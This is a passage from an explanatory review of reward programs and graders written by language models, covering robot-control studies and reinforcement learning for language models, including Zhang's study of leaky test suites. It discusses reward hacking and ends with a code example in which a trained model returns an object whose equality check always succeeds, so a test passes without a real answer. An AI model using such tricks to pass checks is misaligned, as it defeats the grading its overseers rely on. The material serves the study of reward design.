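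Shaping didn't help in FourRooms, where the agent only has to find a goal in four connected rooms. Wang and colleagues suggest that the added bonuses interfered with exploration. The human-written program did worst there, so the problem isn't limited to generated code. The agent without shaping was only 3.9 points ahead of the one with a repaired program, and with ten seeds, that gap could be due to chance.

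Results were similar on LavaGap, where the agent has to get past a strip of lava. An earlier version of the paper reported 88.8% for repaired programs and presented this as one of the method's successes, but the corrected figure is 54.4%, which is below the result without shaping. Generated rewards can also do harm on tasks that agents solve without them. On DoorKey-5×5, the one-shot programs lowered the average from 99.8% to 85.3%.

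In the opposite case, no reward made much difference. BlockedUnlockPickup and MultiRoom-N6 stayed below 1% under all four.

### How much the diagnosis contributes

A repaired program gets more model calls, more training episodes and more advice in the prompt than a one-shot program. Wang and colleagues ran several controls to separate the effects of these advantages. The table gives the success rates for the two puzzles where repair helped most.

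| Procedure | DoorKey-8×8 | KeyCorridor |
|---|---|---|
| No shaping, trained for 4,500 episodes | 4.7% | 12.9% |
| One-shot, trained for 4,500 episodes | 57.9% | 54.8% |
| Rewriting with success rate and average reward only | 68.6% | 11.5% |
| Rewriting with these numbers and the list of mistakes | 87.6% | 70.7% |
| Full repair, with numbers, list and warnings | 97.6% | 86.7% |
| Best of three independent programs | 92.3% | 60.1% |

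Longer training doesn't explain the gain from repair on DoorKey-8×8. The repair procedure uses at most 4,500 episodes, including the probe runs, and one-shot programs did no better with 4,500 episodes than with 3,000. On KeyCorridor, the extra episodes raised the one-shot result from 31.2% to 54.8%, so longer training may account for a good part of the apparent benefit of repair. The main statistical tests compare full repair with an unshaped agent trained for 4,500 episodes, but not with a one-shot program trained for as long.

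Asking again for a better program also wasn't enough when the prompt included only the numbers and no advice. KeyCorridor agents then succeeded in 11.5% of attempts, about as often as without shaping. With full repair, the success rate was 75.2 percentage points higher on KeyCorridor (95% interval 56.0 to 90.7) and 29.0 points higher on DoorKey-8×8 (95% interval 7.9 to 53.5).

Adding the fixed list of mistakes closed most of the gap. On KeyCorridor, it raised the success rate by 59.2 points over the numbers alone, with an interval of 32.1 to 83.5, so a real effect is very likely. The 19.0-point gain on DoorKey-8×8 is inconclusive because its interval includes zero.

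It is unclear whether adding the warnings to the list helps on either puzzle, because both intervals include zero. They run from −1.8 to 30.3 points on DoorKey-8×8 and from −13.6 to 46.7 on KeyCorridor. A single seed accounts for nearly all of the DoorKey gap. On that seed, the agent trained with the list alone reached 1%, compared with 100% under full repair. The other nine agents trained with the list alone average 97.2%, almost the same as full repair. Wang and colleagues see this seed as a hint that warnings can rescue difficult cases, which is possible, but they have only one such case.

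If repair helps mainly because its prompt lists common mistakes, the model could be given that list before it writes the first program. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding the repair prompt's interface description and list of mistakes to the one-shot prompt. They ran Haiku 4.5, Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro on both puzzles, again with ten seeds. The effect of repair varied with the model and the puzzle, and none of the six comparisons remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons. Without correction, six independent tests at the 5% level would produce at least one false positive about 26% of the time if repair had no effect. A search that made four calls to the model and used as many training episodes as repair was also competitive with it.

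This is the paper's fairest test of the repair loop, but it doesn't settle whether diagnosis helps beyond a well-informed first prompt. With ten seeds, the test could easily miss a small benefit. In an earlier trial with Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Grok 4, the quality of one-shot programs varied widely, and repair sometimes helped. That trial used only three seeds per task, so it provides little evidence about any particular model.

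### A test that could not have had an effect

Wang and colleagues also removed the three warnings one at a time, with three seeds for each version. Without the plateau warning, the success rate on KeyCorridor fell from 71% to 18%. But the plateau warning can't appear after a probe run of 500 episodes, so removing it did not change the procedure. As Wang and colleagues recognise, the 53-point drop must come from different programs and chance differences in training.

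This accidental placebo shows how much KeyCorridor results can vary when only a few seeds are used. Removing the weak-shaping warning raised the success rate on KeyCorridor from 71% to 100% and lowered it on DoorKey-8×8 from 93% to 64%, but neither change is convincing on its own. The same is true of a test in which Wang and colleagues removed the text messages about events. Over five seeds, KeyCorridor agents succeeded in 86.8% of attempts without the messages and 55.2% with them. This difference is smaller than the one seen after removing a warning that never appeared, so it is weak evidence for the proposed explanation, plausible as it is, that messages about irrelevant objects led Haiku to write overly specific rewards.

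It also casts some doubt on the 86.7% in the main results. Wang and colleagues repeated the standard procedure on KeyCorridor as the baseline for four of their smaller experiments, with three to five seeds each, and got only 71%, 55%, 53% and 40%. On DoorKey-8×8, the repeats they report were between 93% and 100%, so that result looks much more stable.

Longer probe runs might make repair more reliable. With 800-episode probes, all three KeyCorridor agents reached 100% success, compared with averages of 40% for 500 episodes and 49% for 300. The success rate after a longer run is less noisy, so the model is less likely to rewrite a program that was working. Three seeds are too few to be confident about this.

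### Variation between programs and between training runs

On DoorKey-8×8, one-shot programs had an average success rate of 58.3% and a standard deviation of 47.3 points. A spread that wide is possible only if most agents either nearly always succeed or nearly always fail. To find out whether the code or the training was responsible, Wang and colleagues took five generated programs and trained an agent on each of them with the same five seeds, which gave 25 results. They then split each result into four parts:

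success = overall average + effect of the program + effect of the seed + remainder

Even if all five programs were equally good, their averages would differ a little by chance. The estimate of the variance between programs allows for this:

variance between programs = (MS_program − MS_remainder) / 5

MS_program is five times the variance of the five program averages, and MS_remainder measures the variation that neither the program nor the seed explains. If the programs are equally good, the two are about the same size and the estimate is close to zero. The same formula, with seeds in place of programs, gives the variance between seeds.

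| Task | Due to the program | Due to the seed | Remainder |
|---|---|---|---|
| DoorKey-8×8 | 96% | 0% | 4% |
| KeyCorridor | 50% | 0% | 50% |
| Reacher (robot arm) | 19% | 23% | 57% |
| Hopper (hopping robot) | 7% | 30% | 63% |

On DoorKey-8×8, almost all the variation came from which program the agent received. The 95% interval for this share is 66% to 100%, so the program was probably the main cause. The interval for KeyCorridor, 0% to 90%, is too wide to conclude much. The remaining variation includes cases where a program works with some seeds but not others, and it can't be divided further because each program-seed pair was trained only once.

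If the program decides nearly everything, trying several should work well. Suppose that each program succeeds completely with probability 0.583 and otherwise fails. The probability that at least one of three independent programs succeeds is

1 − (1 − 0.583)³ ≈ 93%

Wang and colleagues generated three programs, gave each a probe run, trained fully on the best, and measured 92.3%. The same calculation for KeyCorridor gives 67%, a poorer fit to the measured 60.1%. Many KeyCorridor programs may have been neither clear successes nor clear failures, or the three programs may have shared a flaw, the explanation Wang and colleagues favour. Selection needs no warnings or list of mistakes, and it could not be statistically distinguished from full repair on either puzzle. On UnlockPickup, selection and repair both reached 24.3%.

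The estimates suggest that a better reward program would make less difference on the two MuJoCo tasks, because more of the variation there comes from training. All of these agents trained with PPO, and the share that comes from training could be different with another algorithm.

### False alarms from the hacking test

The hacking test compares the average reward with the success rate, and an agent making good progress can fail it. Suppose a DoorKey program gives a reward of 0.3 once for getting the key and 0.3 once for opening the door. An agent that has learned to do both but hasn't yet found the goal receives 0.6 per episode and has a success rate of zero. The script then reports reward hacking, although the agent has learned two of the puzzle's three steps and might only need more training.

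Wang and colleagues suspect that such false alarms led to harmful rewrites on KeyCorridor, where removing the test raised the success rate from 71% to 100%, again across three seeds. They kept the test because it catches severe flooding and, in their view, protects slightly against failure on UnlockPickup. However, agents on UnlockPickup succeeded in 21% of attempts with the test and 25% without it.

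The false alarm was certain on the two MuJoCo tasks that involve running and hopping, because these tasks have no definition of success. The robot earns more the further and more steadily it moves. The environment therefore recorded success as false in every episode, while the average reward could be around 2,000, so every probe run met the condition for reward hacking. Haiku then received a warning in capital letters that hacking had been detected, even though the reward may have been good. According to Wang and colleagues, Haiku responded by removing useful terms from the program.

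They replaced the test with one that compares the average return in the two halves of the probe run. If the second half's average is more than 10% lower, the script warns that the return is declining, and if the halves differ by less than 5%, it warns that learning has stalled. The new prompt leaves out the success rate. The table gives the average return per episode, over six seeds for the new test and ten for the others.

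| Training | HalfCheetah (running) | Hopper (hopping) |
|---|---|---|
| Simulator's own reward | 1,864 | 453 |
| One-shot program | 2,190 | 485 |
| Repair with the hacking test | 2,040 | 525 |
| Repair with the new test | 2,215 | 472 |

The false alarms disappeared, but the returns didn't clearly improve. Agents trained with the original test did somewhat worse than one-shot agents on HalfCheetah and somewhat better on Hopper, but both differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The evidence that the test raised false alarms is therefore much stronger than the evidence that it made the trained robots perform worse.

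Repairing the reward program may have been the wrong approach for Hopper. When Wang and colleagues instead used the episodes allotted to probe runs to train longer with the simulator's own reward, for 1,600 episodes in total, the average return rose from 453 to 882.

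## Robot-arm rewards that leave out success and safety

A reward program can leave out success even when the task defines it, unlike the running and hopping tasks in Wang and colleagues' audit. In a student course project, dated 2025 and not peer reviewed, GPT-4o wrote such a program for a simulated robot arm that has to slide an object to a target. The students then tried several ways to improve the reward and make the arm move more safely, but some raised one measure while lowering another.

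### A sliding reward with no bonus for success

At every step, the program returned

r = −d − 0.01·|a|

where d is the object's distance from the target and |a| is the size of the arm's action. With d in metres, an action of size 1 costs as much as 1 centimetre of distance.

The reward still favours moving the object onto the target, so the formula doesn't point the agent in the wrong direction. The trouble is that the last few centimetres hardly affect the total. Suppose that success means stopping within 5 centimetres, that an episode lasts 50 steps and that the object starts half a metre away. In one attempt, the object moves steadily for 10 steps and stops 6 centimetres short, which is a failure. In another, it takes 20 steps and stops at 4 centimetres, which is a success. Ignoring the small cost of the actions, the totals are

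failure: −(10 × 0.28) − (40 × 0.06) = −5.2

success: −(20 × 0.27) − (30 × 0.04) = −6.6

The failure scores higher because the object spent less time far from the target. GPT-4o's program for a second task, picking and placing an object, avoided this problem by returning 1 whenever the object was within 0.05 of the target and −d otherwise. Under that rule, the slow success would have earned about 25 points, while the quick failure would still have earned −5.2.

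The students trained agents for up to 500,000 steps and tested each in 100 attempts. The agent trained on the sliding reward succeeded in 14% of attempts. After GPT-4o revised the reward program using training results, as in Eureka, the success rate rose to 64%. On pick-and-place, revision raised the success rate from 37% to 52%. The students did not test the first sliding program with a success bonus as the only change, so the missing bonus is a plausible but unproven cause of the low success rate.

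### How far to trust the reward–success correlation

To measure how well each reward matched the task, the students also calculated the correlation between an episode's total reward and its success, counted as 1 or 0. For the sliding task, the correlation was 0.28 with the first program and 0.87 with the revised one.

This correlation depends on the policy as well as the reward. Let p be the success rate, and let g be the difference between the average totals of successful and failed episodes, measured in standard deviations within each group. If both groups have the same spread, the correlation is

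r = g√(p(1 − p)) / √(1 + g²p(1 − p))

For the sliding task, the reported figures imply that g was about 0.8 before revision and 3.7 after it. A g of 3.7 would give a correlation of 0.79 even at the first agent's success rate of 14%, so the higher success rate explains little of the improvement.

But g also depends on how the agent fails. If all the failures are near misses, their total rewards will be close to those of the successes. If another agent leaves the object half a metre away whenever it fails, the same reward program will easily separate its successes from its failures. A fairer comparison would score the same episodes with both programs.

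The correlation between reward and success can also be high when the agent almost never succeeds. One pick-and-place agent succeeded in 3% of attempts, and its correlation was 0.99. With 100 attempts, that would mean the reward separated three successes from 97 failures. Perhaps the object started close to its target in those three. The correlation also doesn't measure differences among the failures, which are most of what an untrained agent has to learn from. For example, a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, given once per episode, correlates perfectly with success, but an untrained agent may never receive the 1.

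### Success with abrupt motion, and smooth motion without success

That 3% result came from one of three changes the students made in an attempt to prevent reward hacking and unsafe motion.

The first change was a penalty for departing from a reference policy, which the students had trained on a reward for success alone. The agent maximised its total reward minus β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much its action probabilities differ from those of the reference policy. The second change subtracted penalties for large actions, sudden changes of action and events such as dropping the object. Each penalty was the square of the amount by which a measurement exceeded its limit. For the third change, GPT-4o wrote three reward programs, and the agent received the lowest of their values at each step so that it could not gain reward from a flaw in only one of them.

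The table gives the results on pick-and-place. The last two columns show how often the size of an action, or its change from the previous action, exceeded a limit. The students call the second measure jerk.

| Reward or training method | Success | Correlation | Large actions | Jerk violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First GPT-4o program | 37% | 0.88 | 34.1% | 31.8% |
| Revised program | 52% | 0.96 | 15.5% | 24.4% |
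| Reference-policy penalty, β = 0.01 | 93% | 0.72 | 23.3% | 57.5% |
| Physics penalties | 3% | 0.99 | 59.2% | 0.1% |
| Lowest of three rewards | 4% | 0.97 | 6.4% | 0.0% |

Choosing the reward with the highest correlation would mean picking the physics penalties, which produced the least successful agent, while the agent with the lowest correlation was by far the most successful. Its correlation is low partly because of the formula. With the revised program's g, a rise in success from 52% to 93% would by itself lower the correlation from 0.96 to 0.87.

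The most successful agent also made the most abrupt movements. The reference policy's own reward didn't discourage such movements, so staying close to that policy didn't encourage the agent to move smoothly. For handling a fragile object, an agent with 93% success and jerk violations on more than half of all steps could be worse than one with 52% success and fewer violations.

The physics penalties nearly eliminated abrupt changes, but large actions became almost four times as common. The arm may have been receiving strong, nearly constant commands. Neither measure records force, so it isn't clear that this motion was safer.

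Penalties can also stop an agent from learning a task even when its reward ranks behaviors correctly. Until the arm learns to grasp, moving brings penalties and no success, so the arm can get a higher reward by moving less. Taking the lowest of three rewards may cause a similar problem. If one program gives a low value to everything short of success, that value is the lowest until the arm succeeds, which hides any reward the other two programs give for partial progress.

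The same changes reduced success much less on the sliding task, from 64% without physics penalties to 62% with them. Large actions fell from 11.9% to 2.9%, and jerk violations from 14.3% to 4.8%. The students suggest that smooth motion suits sliding, whereas grasping and lifting need repeated corrections. But penalties ten times as strong reduced sliding success to zero, so someone still has to tune them for each task.

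The 93% result was equally sensitive. Pick-and-place success fell to 17% with β at 0.1 instead of 0.01, and to 4% with β at 1. The report gives no results for repeated training runs, and the accidental placebo in Wang and colleagues' experiments showed that a single large improvement is weak evidence that a method works.

### Writing safety into the prompt

Adding penalties to a finished reward is risky because a safety term that outweighs the others can make the robot too cautious, as Ma, Liang and colleagues (2024) had already pointed out in *DrEureka*. DrEureka extends Eureka to physical robots, and its prompt asks GPT-4 to include safety from the start so that it can balance all the terms together.

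In one experiment, a four-legged robot had to run at 2 metres per second. The basic prompt specified only that speed. The safety prompt also included the information that the policy would run on a real robot and should be steady, with the torso near a height of 0.34 metres, the body level, and the legs moving smoothly within their joint limits.

Without these instructions, GPT-4's final program rewarded the right speed and penalised abrupt actions and rotation. With them, it multiplied five terms:

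R = e^(−|v − 2|) · e^(−5|h − 0.34|) · e^(−5q) · L · e^(−0.1c)

Here v is forward speed, h is torso height, q is the error in orientation and c is the change in action. L is 0 if any joint is beyond its limit and 1 otherwise. Because the terms are multiplied, running at the perfect speed can't make up for a joint beyond its limit. A torso 10 centimetres too low reduces the reward by 39%, as does a speed error of half a metre per second.

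| Prompt | Speed in simulation (m/s) | Speed on the real robot (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Without safety instructions | 1.83 | 0.00 |
| With safety instructions | 1.70 | 1.21 |

In simulation, the robot trained without the instructions moved forward with three of its feet and its hip dragging on the ground. In the real world, it fell on its face at the starting line. Ranking the two programs by simulated speed would have favored the one that failed. The comparison covers only one final program per prompt, so it can't show how often the instructions would help.

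DrEureka also has GPT-4 choose ranges for domain randomisation, which varies properties such as friction and motor strength during training so that the policy can cope with differences between simulation and reality. This raised the average real-world speed to 1.66 metres per second, compared with 1.32 for a human-designed reward and ranges.

An instruction in the prompt doesn't guarantee a corresponding term in the code. The prompt for a robot hand that had to rotate a cube included an instruction to make the policy smooth and steady. GPT-4's final program penalises moving the cube sideways, dropping it and moving the fingers far from their starting position, but has no term for smooth finger motion. It also defines a coefficient for an angular velocity penalty but never uses it. The hand still turned the cube further on average than a hand trained with the human-designed setup, but it held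 the cube for an average of 16.3 seconds out of 20, while the other hand never dropped it.

The writing takes little time, but it requires knowledge of the robot. Someone had to supply the torso height, and for another task the prompt includes a suggested scale of 0.00001 for motor torque. Simulation can't show which randomisation ranges will work best, so Ma and colleagues also tested policies from all 16 sets of ranges on the real robot. Such tests can be hazardous. When they left out the step that limits the ranges to values a trained policy can handle, 15 of 16 policies moved the robot in a jerky and dangerous way.

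### Having people compare the driving

Some requirements are hard to put into a prompt. A passenger can usually tell good driving from bad but would struggle to define the difference. *REvolve* (Hazra, Sygkounas and colleagues, 2024) therefore replaced the success metric with people's preferences.

GPT-4 Turbo writes 16 reward programs per generation, and the system trains a simulated driver on each. People watch pairs of 30- to 40-second clips, choose the better driving, and tick boxes for what was good or needs work. The system adds the ticked feedback to the prompt, and GPT-4 Turbo then changes one term of a successful program or combines terms from two.

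The Elo system, best known from chess, turns the choices into scores. Every policy starts at 1,500. If A and B have scores σ_A and σ_B, the expected result for A is

E_A = 1 / (1 + 10^((σ_B − σ_A)/400))

After the comparison, A's score changes by 32 × (result − E_A), where the result is 1 for a win, 0.5 for a tie and 0 for a loss. Beating an opponent with the same score therefore adds 16 points. People only have to say which of two clips is better, so they don't need to keep a rating scale consistent as the driving improves.

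A new group of evaluators compared the best policies from each method:

| Driver | Elo score |
|---|---|
| Human | 1,586 |
| REvolve with human feedback | 1,575 |
| REvolve with a hand-written metric | 1,529 |
| Eureka with human feedback | 1,499 |
| Hand-written reward | 1,397 |

Taken literally, the 11-point gap at the top means that evaluators would prefer the human driver 52% of the time, but that doesn't make the policy nearly as safe. When Hazra and colleagues trained a new agent with the same reward program in heavier traffic, it lasted 135 steps on average before a collision or another failure ended the attempt, while the human driver completed all 1,000. They suspect that the agent's vision system sometimes missed oncoming cars, which a better reward might not fix. Still, people who watch half a minute of driving will seldom see a rare accident, so their choices may reflect comfort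 and style more than safety.

This method needs far more human work than writing a few sentences in a prompt. Ten people each judged 20 pairs per generation, or 1,400 judgements over seven generations. If they watched the clips one after the other, one search required 23 to 31 hours of viewing. Training took about 50 hours per generation on 16 A100 processors, and Hazra and colleagues could run only two searches per task.

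People watching videos would also be poor judges of the sliding task, because an object 4 centimetres from its target looks much like one 6 centimetres away. A line of code can measure the distance exactly.

### Having a model watch the videos

*ROOT* (Sadikoglu, Taparia and colleagues, 2026) replaces the human viewers with a model. The user describes a behaviour in a sentence, such as making a four-legged robot crawl sideways like a crab with its body low and stable. Claude Sonnet 4.5 writes a reward program, the system trains a policy, and Gemini 3.1 Pro watches videos of the robot from several angles and describes how its behaviour differs from the request.

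ROOT stores every attempt in a tree, including the program, the training results, the video comments and the lessons drawn from them. Before each revision, one instance of the language model proposes which earlier program to change and how, a second criticises the proposal, and a third writes the final plan. If a change makes the robot perform worse, the search can return to an earlier version, which Eureka's search cannot do.

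Both the history and the video comments appear to help. On three tasks, the average score on measures of leg coordination was 51% for the full system, 11% without the history and 2% without either. However, the reported spread covers repeated tests of a selected policy, not repeated searches, so some of these differences could be due to chance in which programs each search produced.

Excluding ties, human raters preferred ROOT's robots to those of the other methods in 51% to 63% of comparisons, depending on the behaviour. The lowest figure is close to chance. Three other video models gave ROOT an average score of 4.14 out of 5, compared with 3.56 for the best alternative.

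The panel's scores can be misleading. It gave 3.94 to a trotting robot that scored 0% on a measure that multiplies survival, speed, leg coordination and smoothness. The robot was trained with LAPP, a method that learns from a language model's preferences. One very low factor can produce a 0%, so that result doesn't show which part failed. Sadikoglu and colleagues conclude that the video scores alone can't establish correct coordination. Gemini's comments during the search could have the same weakness, and they directly influence the next reward program.

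ROOT needs less input from its users than REvolve, but engineers still supply some of the requirements. For trotting and pacing, the prompt requires reward terms for orientation, body height, foot timing and foot spacing. The trotting policy also worked on a real robot, where it produced less joint jerk on average than the manufacturer's controller over seven or eight trials of each. For that test, friction and body mass had been varied during training, and the operators limited the commanded speed to 0.6 metres per second.

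## Model-written graders in language model training

A reward program can also be used to train a language model. The language model is then the policy, and an episode is usually one answer to one question. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program called a grader scores each answer. It may compare the final number in a mathematics answer with a reference answer, or run a programming answer against a test suite, which is a set of inputs with expected outputs. Some systems now have another language model write the graders, because a training set can mix many kinds of question and each kind needs its own grader.

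A false positive is a wrong answer that earns the reward, and a false negative is a right answer that doesn't. Both matter because of how the training algorithm uses the scores. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common choice, samples several answers to the same question and gives each one an advantage:

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely. If a grader accepts three of eight answers, two right and one wrong, each of the three gets an advantage of 1.29, so training reinforces the wrong answer as strongly as the right ones. If the grader accepts only the wrong answer, that answer gets an advantage of 2.65.

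### A checker that searches for the reference answer

Suppose the question is: "A box holds 12 eggs. Anna buys 2 boxes and uses half of the eggs. How many are left?" The reference answer is 12, and a model writes this grader:

```python
def grade(question, response, reference):
    return 1.0 if reference in response else 0.0
```

If a grader only checks whether a response contains the correct answer, "12", it rewards a response that repeats that a box holds 12 eggs and then ends in "The answer is 24". The policy could learn to restate the question, or to add a long list of numbers to every answer. The grader also gives no reward to "A dozen eggs are left", which is correct but doesn't contain "12".

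A stricter version reads only the last number:

```python
    numbers = re.findall(r"-?\d+", response)
    return 1.0 if numbers and numbers[-1] == reference else 0.0
```

The tighter rule rejects 24, but it also rejects "12 eggs are left, enough for 4 omelettes" and "12.0", which the search splits into 12 and 0. It replaces some false positives with false negatives. Both versions run without error and return a number.

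### RLAR and its library of graders

*RLAR* (Feng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) automates choosing and building graders. An agent, which runs on GPT-5 in the main experiments, receives a question, the answer to be scored and a reference answer. It picks a grader from a library or, if none is suitable, builds one and adds it to the library.

For tasks with checkable answers, the agent proposes up to five ways of scoring, chooses one and writes it as a Python function. For tasks such as open conversation, it searches Hugging Face, a public repository of models, for a reward model, which is a language model trained to score text. It then downloads the model and writes code to call it. The agent relies on the model's documentation, and Feng and colleagues acknowledge that inflated claims there could mislead it.

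Before a new grader enters the library, the system checks a downloaded model's description against its original documentation, or analyses a script's code and runs it. Of 118 scripts, 112 worked, meaning that the function loaded, accepted one made-up question, answer and reference, and returned a number. The egg checker would pass this test, and so would a function that always returns 1. Feng and colleagues don't report how often the scripts accept wrong answers or reject correct ones.

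The names of the generated scripts suggest that some criteria were much harder to check than others. Exact_Numeric_Match has a clear rule to apply. A short Python function can easily return a number for No_Unsupported_Claims or Plagiarism_Check, but it can hardly judge either.

Feng and colleagues also used a model, GPT-5, to write reference answers where the data had no human-written solution. If GPT-5's solution is wrong, even a grader that compares answers with it perfectly rewards the same mistake and marks the correct answer wrong.

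The table compares language models trained with different sources of reward. The average covers mathematics, programming, translation and conversation. GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems.

| Source of reward | Llama-3.1-8B: average | Llama-3.1-8B: GSM8K | Qwen3-8B: average | Qwen3-8B: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 37.8 | 60.5 | 29.1 | 32.0 |
| Best of four existing reward models | 34.1 | 44.6 | 39.1 | 51.7 |
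| GPT-5 scoring every answer | 39.9 | 72.0 | 45.9 | 92.0 |
| Graders chosen by people | 33.6 | 42.4 | 44.4 | 95.3 |
| RLAR | 41.7 | 73.6 | 47.2 | 93.7 |

RLAR has the best average for both models. It also used 24 million GPT-5 tokens in a training run, compared with 120 million for having GPT-5 score every answer. But the table has no error bars, and one result suggests that chance or the mix of tasks had a large effect. Llama's GSM8K score fell by 18 points with the graders chosen by people, even though the reward for those questions was the same numeric match that the benchmark uses.

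Some of the differences in GSM8K scores reflect answer format. The instructions require four hash signs before the final answer, but three of the reward models trained Qwen to box its answers, as another set of problems requires, and its GSM8K score fell to zero. Feng and colleagues call this format hacking. The zeros show that these reward models did not enforce the instruction, but not how many of the boxed answers were right. Part of the rise from 32.0 to 93.7 with RLAR may likewise come from training Qwen to put the number in the right place.

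It is also unclear how much of the grading the scripts did. Performance on mathematics and programming dropped when Feng and colleagues removed the part of the system that writes scripts. But they report that 96.4% of calls went to reward models, so at most 3.6% went to scripts, even though half of the main training questions were mathematics or programming. The call figures cover about 8,000 questions and the main training set has about 11,000, so the two may contain different mixes of tasks. Either way, RLAR's results are mainly evidence about matching questions to graders, and only weak evidence that generated scripts grade correctly.

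### Training on tests that accept wrong programs

Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, measured what false positives do to a trained model. Zhang preregistered the main hypotheses and analyses before collecting the data. The study used MBPP, a 2021 benchmark of short Python problems with about three tests each, and MBPP+, which adds about 105 tests per problem. The comparison shows what a weak test suite does in training, but it isn't evidence about how often tests written by a language model are wrong, because the benchmark's makers supplied the original tests and an automatic generator produced the extra ones.

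To find weak tests, Zhang had Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B, a small programming model, write 16 programs for each of the 250 training problems before training it. For 77 problems, at least one program passed the original tests but failed the extra ones. Zhang then trained the model with GRPO for 400 steps, using the original tests as the reward in one set of five runs and only the extra tests in another set. Both sets used the same problems and random seeds.

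During training on the original tests, 45.9% of the rewarded programs on the 77 weak problems failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other problems. The check before training, which took little compute, therefore predicted where the false positives would occur. Repeating the experiment with two other small models gave similar results.

A program that fails the extra tests isn't necessarily wrong, so Zhang classified all 2,821 such programs from the Qwen runs, using written rules for each problem. About 48% were verifiably wrong (interval 36% to 61%), compared with 69% under an earlier version of the rules. Most of the difference came from faults in the extra tests.

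After training, Zhang tested both sets of models on 292 new problems and scored their answers with the extra tests. The models trained on the extra tests scored only 0.20 percentage points higher (90% interval: −0.42 to 0.74). The upper limit is below the preregistered margin of 1.5 points. But training itself improved scores by only about 2 points, so a loss of 0.75 points, roughly the upper limit, would still be about a third of the gain. The reward during training was more misleading. It was 8.37 points higher with the original tests than with the extra ones.

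False positives didn't become more common during training, and the untrained models already made the same kinds of mistakes. Zhang concludes that the weak tests rewarded existing errors but didn't teach the models to look for new ones. An 800-step repeat with the two other models also found no increase, although it could easily have missed a modest one in one of them. The results could differ for larger models and longer tasks.

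### Random and repeated mistakes

A weak test suite accepts the same wrong program every time. Suppose instead that a grader gives the wrong verdict at random with probability q. A right answer then earns 1 − q on average and a wrong one earns q, so the difference is

(1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q

At q = 0.15, right answers still earn 0.7 more than wrong ones on average, and the policy can learn from that difference with enough samples. But a wrong program that always passes earns the same reward as a right one, so more samples don't help.

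Experiments that Zhang cites are consistent with this. Plesner and colleagues found that random errors of up to 15% did little damage. Egashira and colleagues added systematic false positives to arithmetic tasks, with results ranging from a plateau below the best performance to a collapse in training. The damage depended on the pattern of the errors as well as their number. In Zhang's own runs, the errors were systematic but mostly confined to some of the problems, which may be one reason they did so little harm.

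### Tests that reject correct programs

Zhang's audit also shows how generating more tests can create false negatives. A test generator can easily produce new inputs, but it needs a source for the expected outputs. MBPP+ gets them by running the benchmark's own solution to each problem.

One problem is to find the length of the longest run of capital letters in a text. The benchmark's solution overwrites the longest length it has found when it reaches a shorter run. For "Aaa" it returns 0, although the answer is 1. As a result, 48 of the 102 extra tests have wrong expected outputs, so every correct program fails the suite. A program with the same bug would pass those 48 tests.

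Another problem specifies whole numbers, but three of its extra tests use decimals, which can crash a correct program. A third problem is to check whether the brackets in an expression are balanced. One of its tests uses an empty expression, but the description doesn't specify the correct result for that case.

If a language model wrote the solution, any misunderstanding in it would carry over to the expected outputs, no matter how many tests there were.

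### Finding false positives by reading the code

Running more tests is not always enough, so another option is to have a strong model read and score the accepted programs. Zhang tried this in an exploratory follow-up and measured the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen correct program a better score than a randomly chosen false positive. Guessing would give 0.5. On programs from the two other small models, GPT-5.6 reached 0.96 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro about 0.90.

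DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored only 0.62 when reviewing its own programs, and MiMo-v2.5-Pro, another large model, scored 0.64 on its own. Each did about as badly on the other's programs, so favouritism doesn't seem to be the cause. Strong models' mistakes may be harder to see. A strong model's review is therefore least reliable when the policy in training is also strong.

### Environments simulated by a language model

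In some systems, a language model also simulates the environment in which the trained model acts. For example, when the trained model calls a function to book a flight, the simulator writes the reply and updates the list of bookings. A correct grader can then give the wrong reward because the record it reads is wrong. If the simulator replies "Booked" but adds no booking, a grader that checks the list gives no reward for a correct action, while one that reads the reply rewards a booking that doesn't exist.

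*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured such errors on 400 actions from 167 simulated environments. The researchers gave each of seven models the complete current state, the action and the code that implements it, then compared the models' predictions with the results of running the code. The table shows the results for DeepSeek-V3.2 with its reasoning mode off.

| Changes to the state that the action should cause | Correct reply | Correct new state |
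|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 100% |
| 1 or 2 | 80% | 22% |
| 3 to 6 | 76.5% | 8.5% |
| 7 to 12 | 26% | 4% |

All seven models almost always got the state right when nothing should change, but did much worse when something should. For actions with up to six changes, DeepSeek's replies were usually correct even when its new state was wrong, so an agent that saw only the replies would rarely detect the error.

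The strict scoring may exaggerate the problem, since a single wrong field makes the whole state count as wrong. Some results also depend on information the given state may not contain, such as the current time, so no simulator could predict them exactly. Requiring replies to match exactly produced clear false negatives. When an action failed, Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched the expected reply only 15% of the time, because it gave the error message without the structure around it.

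When the code exists, it is safer to run it, and Liu and colleagues did this to obtain their reference results. A simulator is most useful when there is no code to run, but its errors are also harder to measure in that case.

### Checking environments before training

Executable environments can also be broken. In *Train What You Deploy*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) checked all 14,601 instances of a public collection of terminal tasks before using it for training. In these tasks, an agent works in a computer's command line, for example to repair a configuration file. The researchers built each environment in the training sandbox and tested its starting state, repeating attempts that failed for temporary reasons, such as a network fault.

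About 1,000 instances (6.9%) were invalid, including 5.9% whose starting state failed its own test. Without the sweep, an agent could score zero on such a task whatever it did. Li and colleagues also rerun the starting test before each attempt and discard the attempt if the test fails, so a broken environment doesn't count as the agent's failure.

The sweep checks that an environment starts correctly, but it never runs the test of the final state, so a grader that accepted every answer would pass. Running that test on the untouched environment, where it should fail, would expose such a grader.

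### When the trained model can fool its grader

A robot simulator tracks the cup independently of the reward program, so a success metric can reveal that the reward is wrong. In language model training, the grader is often the only measure of success. If it accepts 24 as the number of eggs, the training curve rises and nothing in the run reveals the error. Zhang could identify the false positives only with a second test suite and a long audit.

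The trained model also produces the text or code that the grader processes, so it may be able to interfere with the grading. Suppose that a test checks whether `square(3) == 9`, and the model writes:

```python
class Match:
    def __eq__(self, other):
        return True

def square(n):
    return Match()
```

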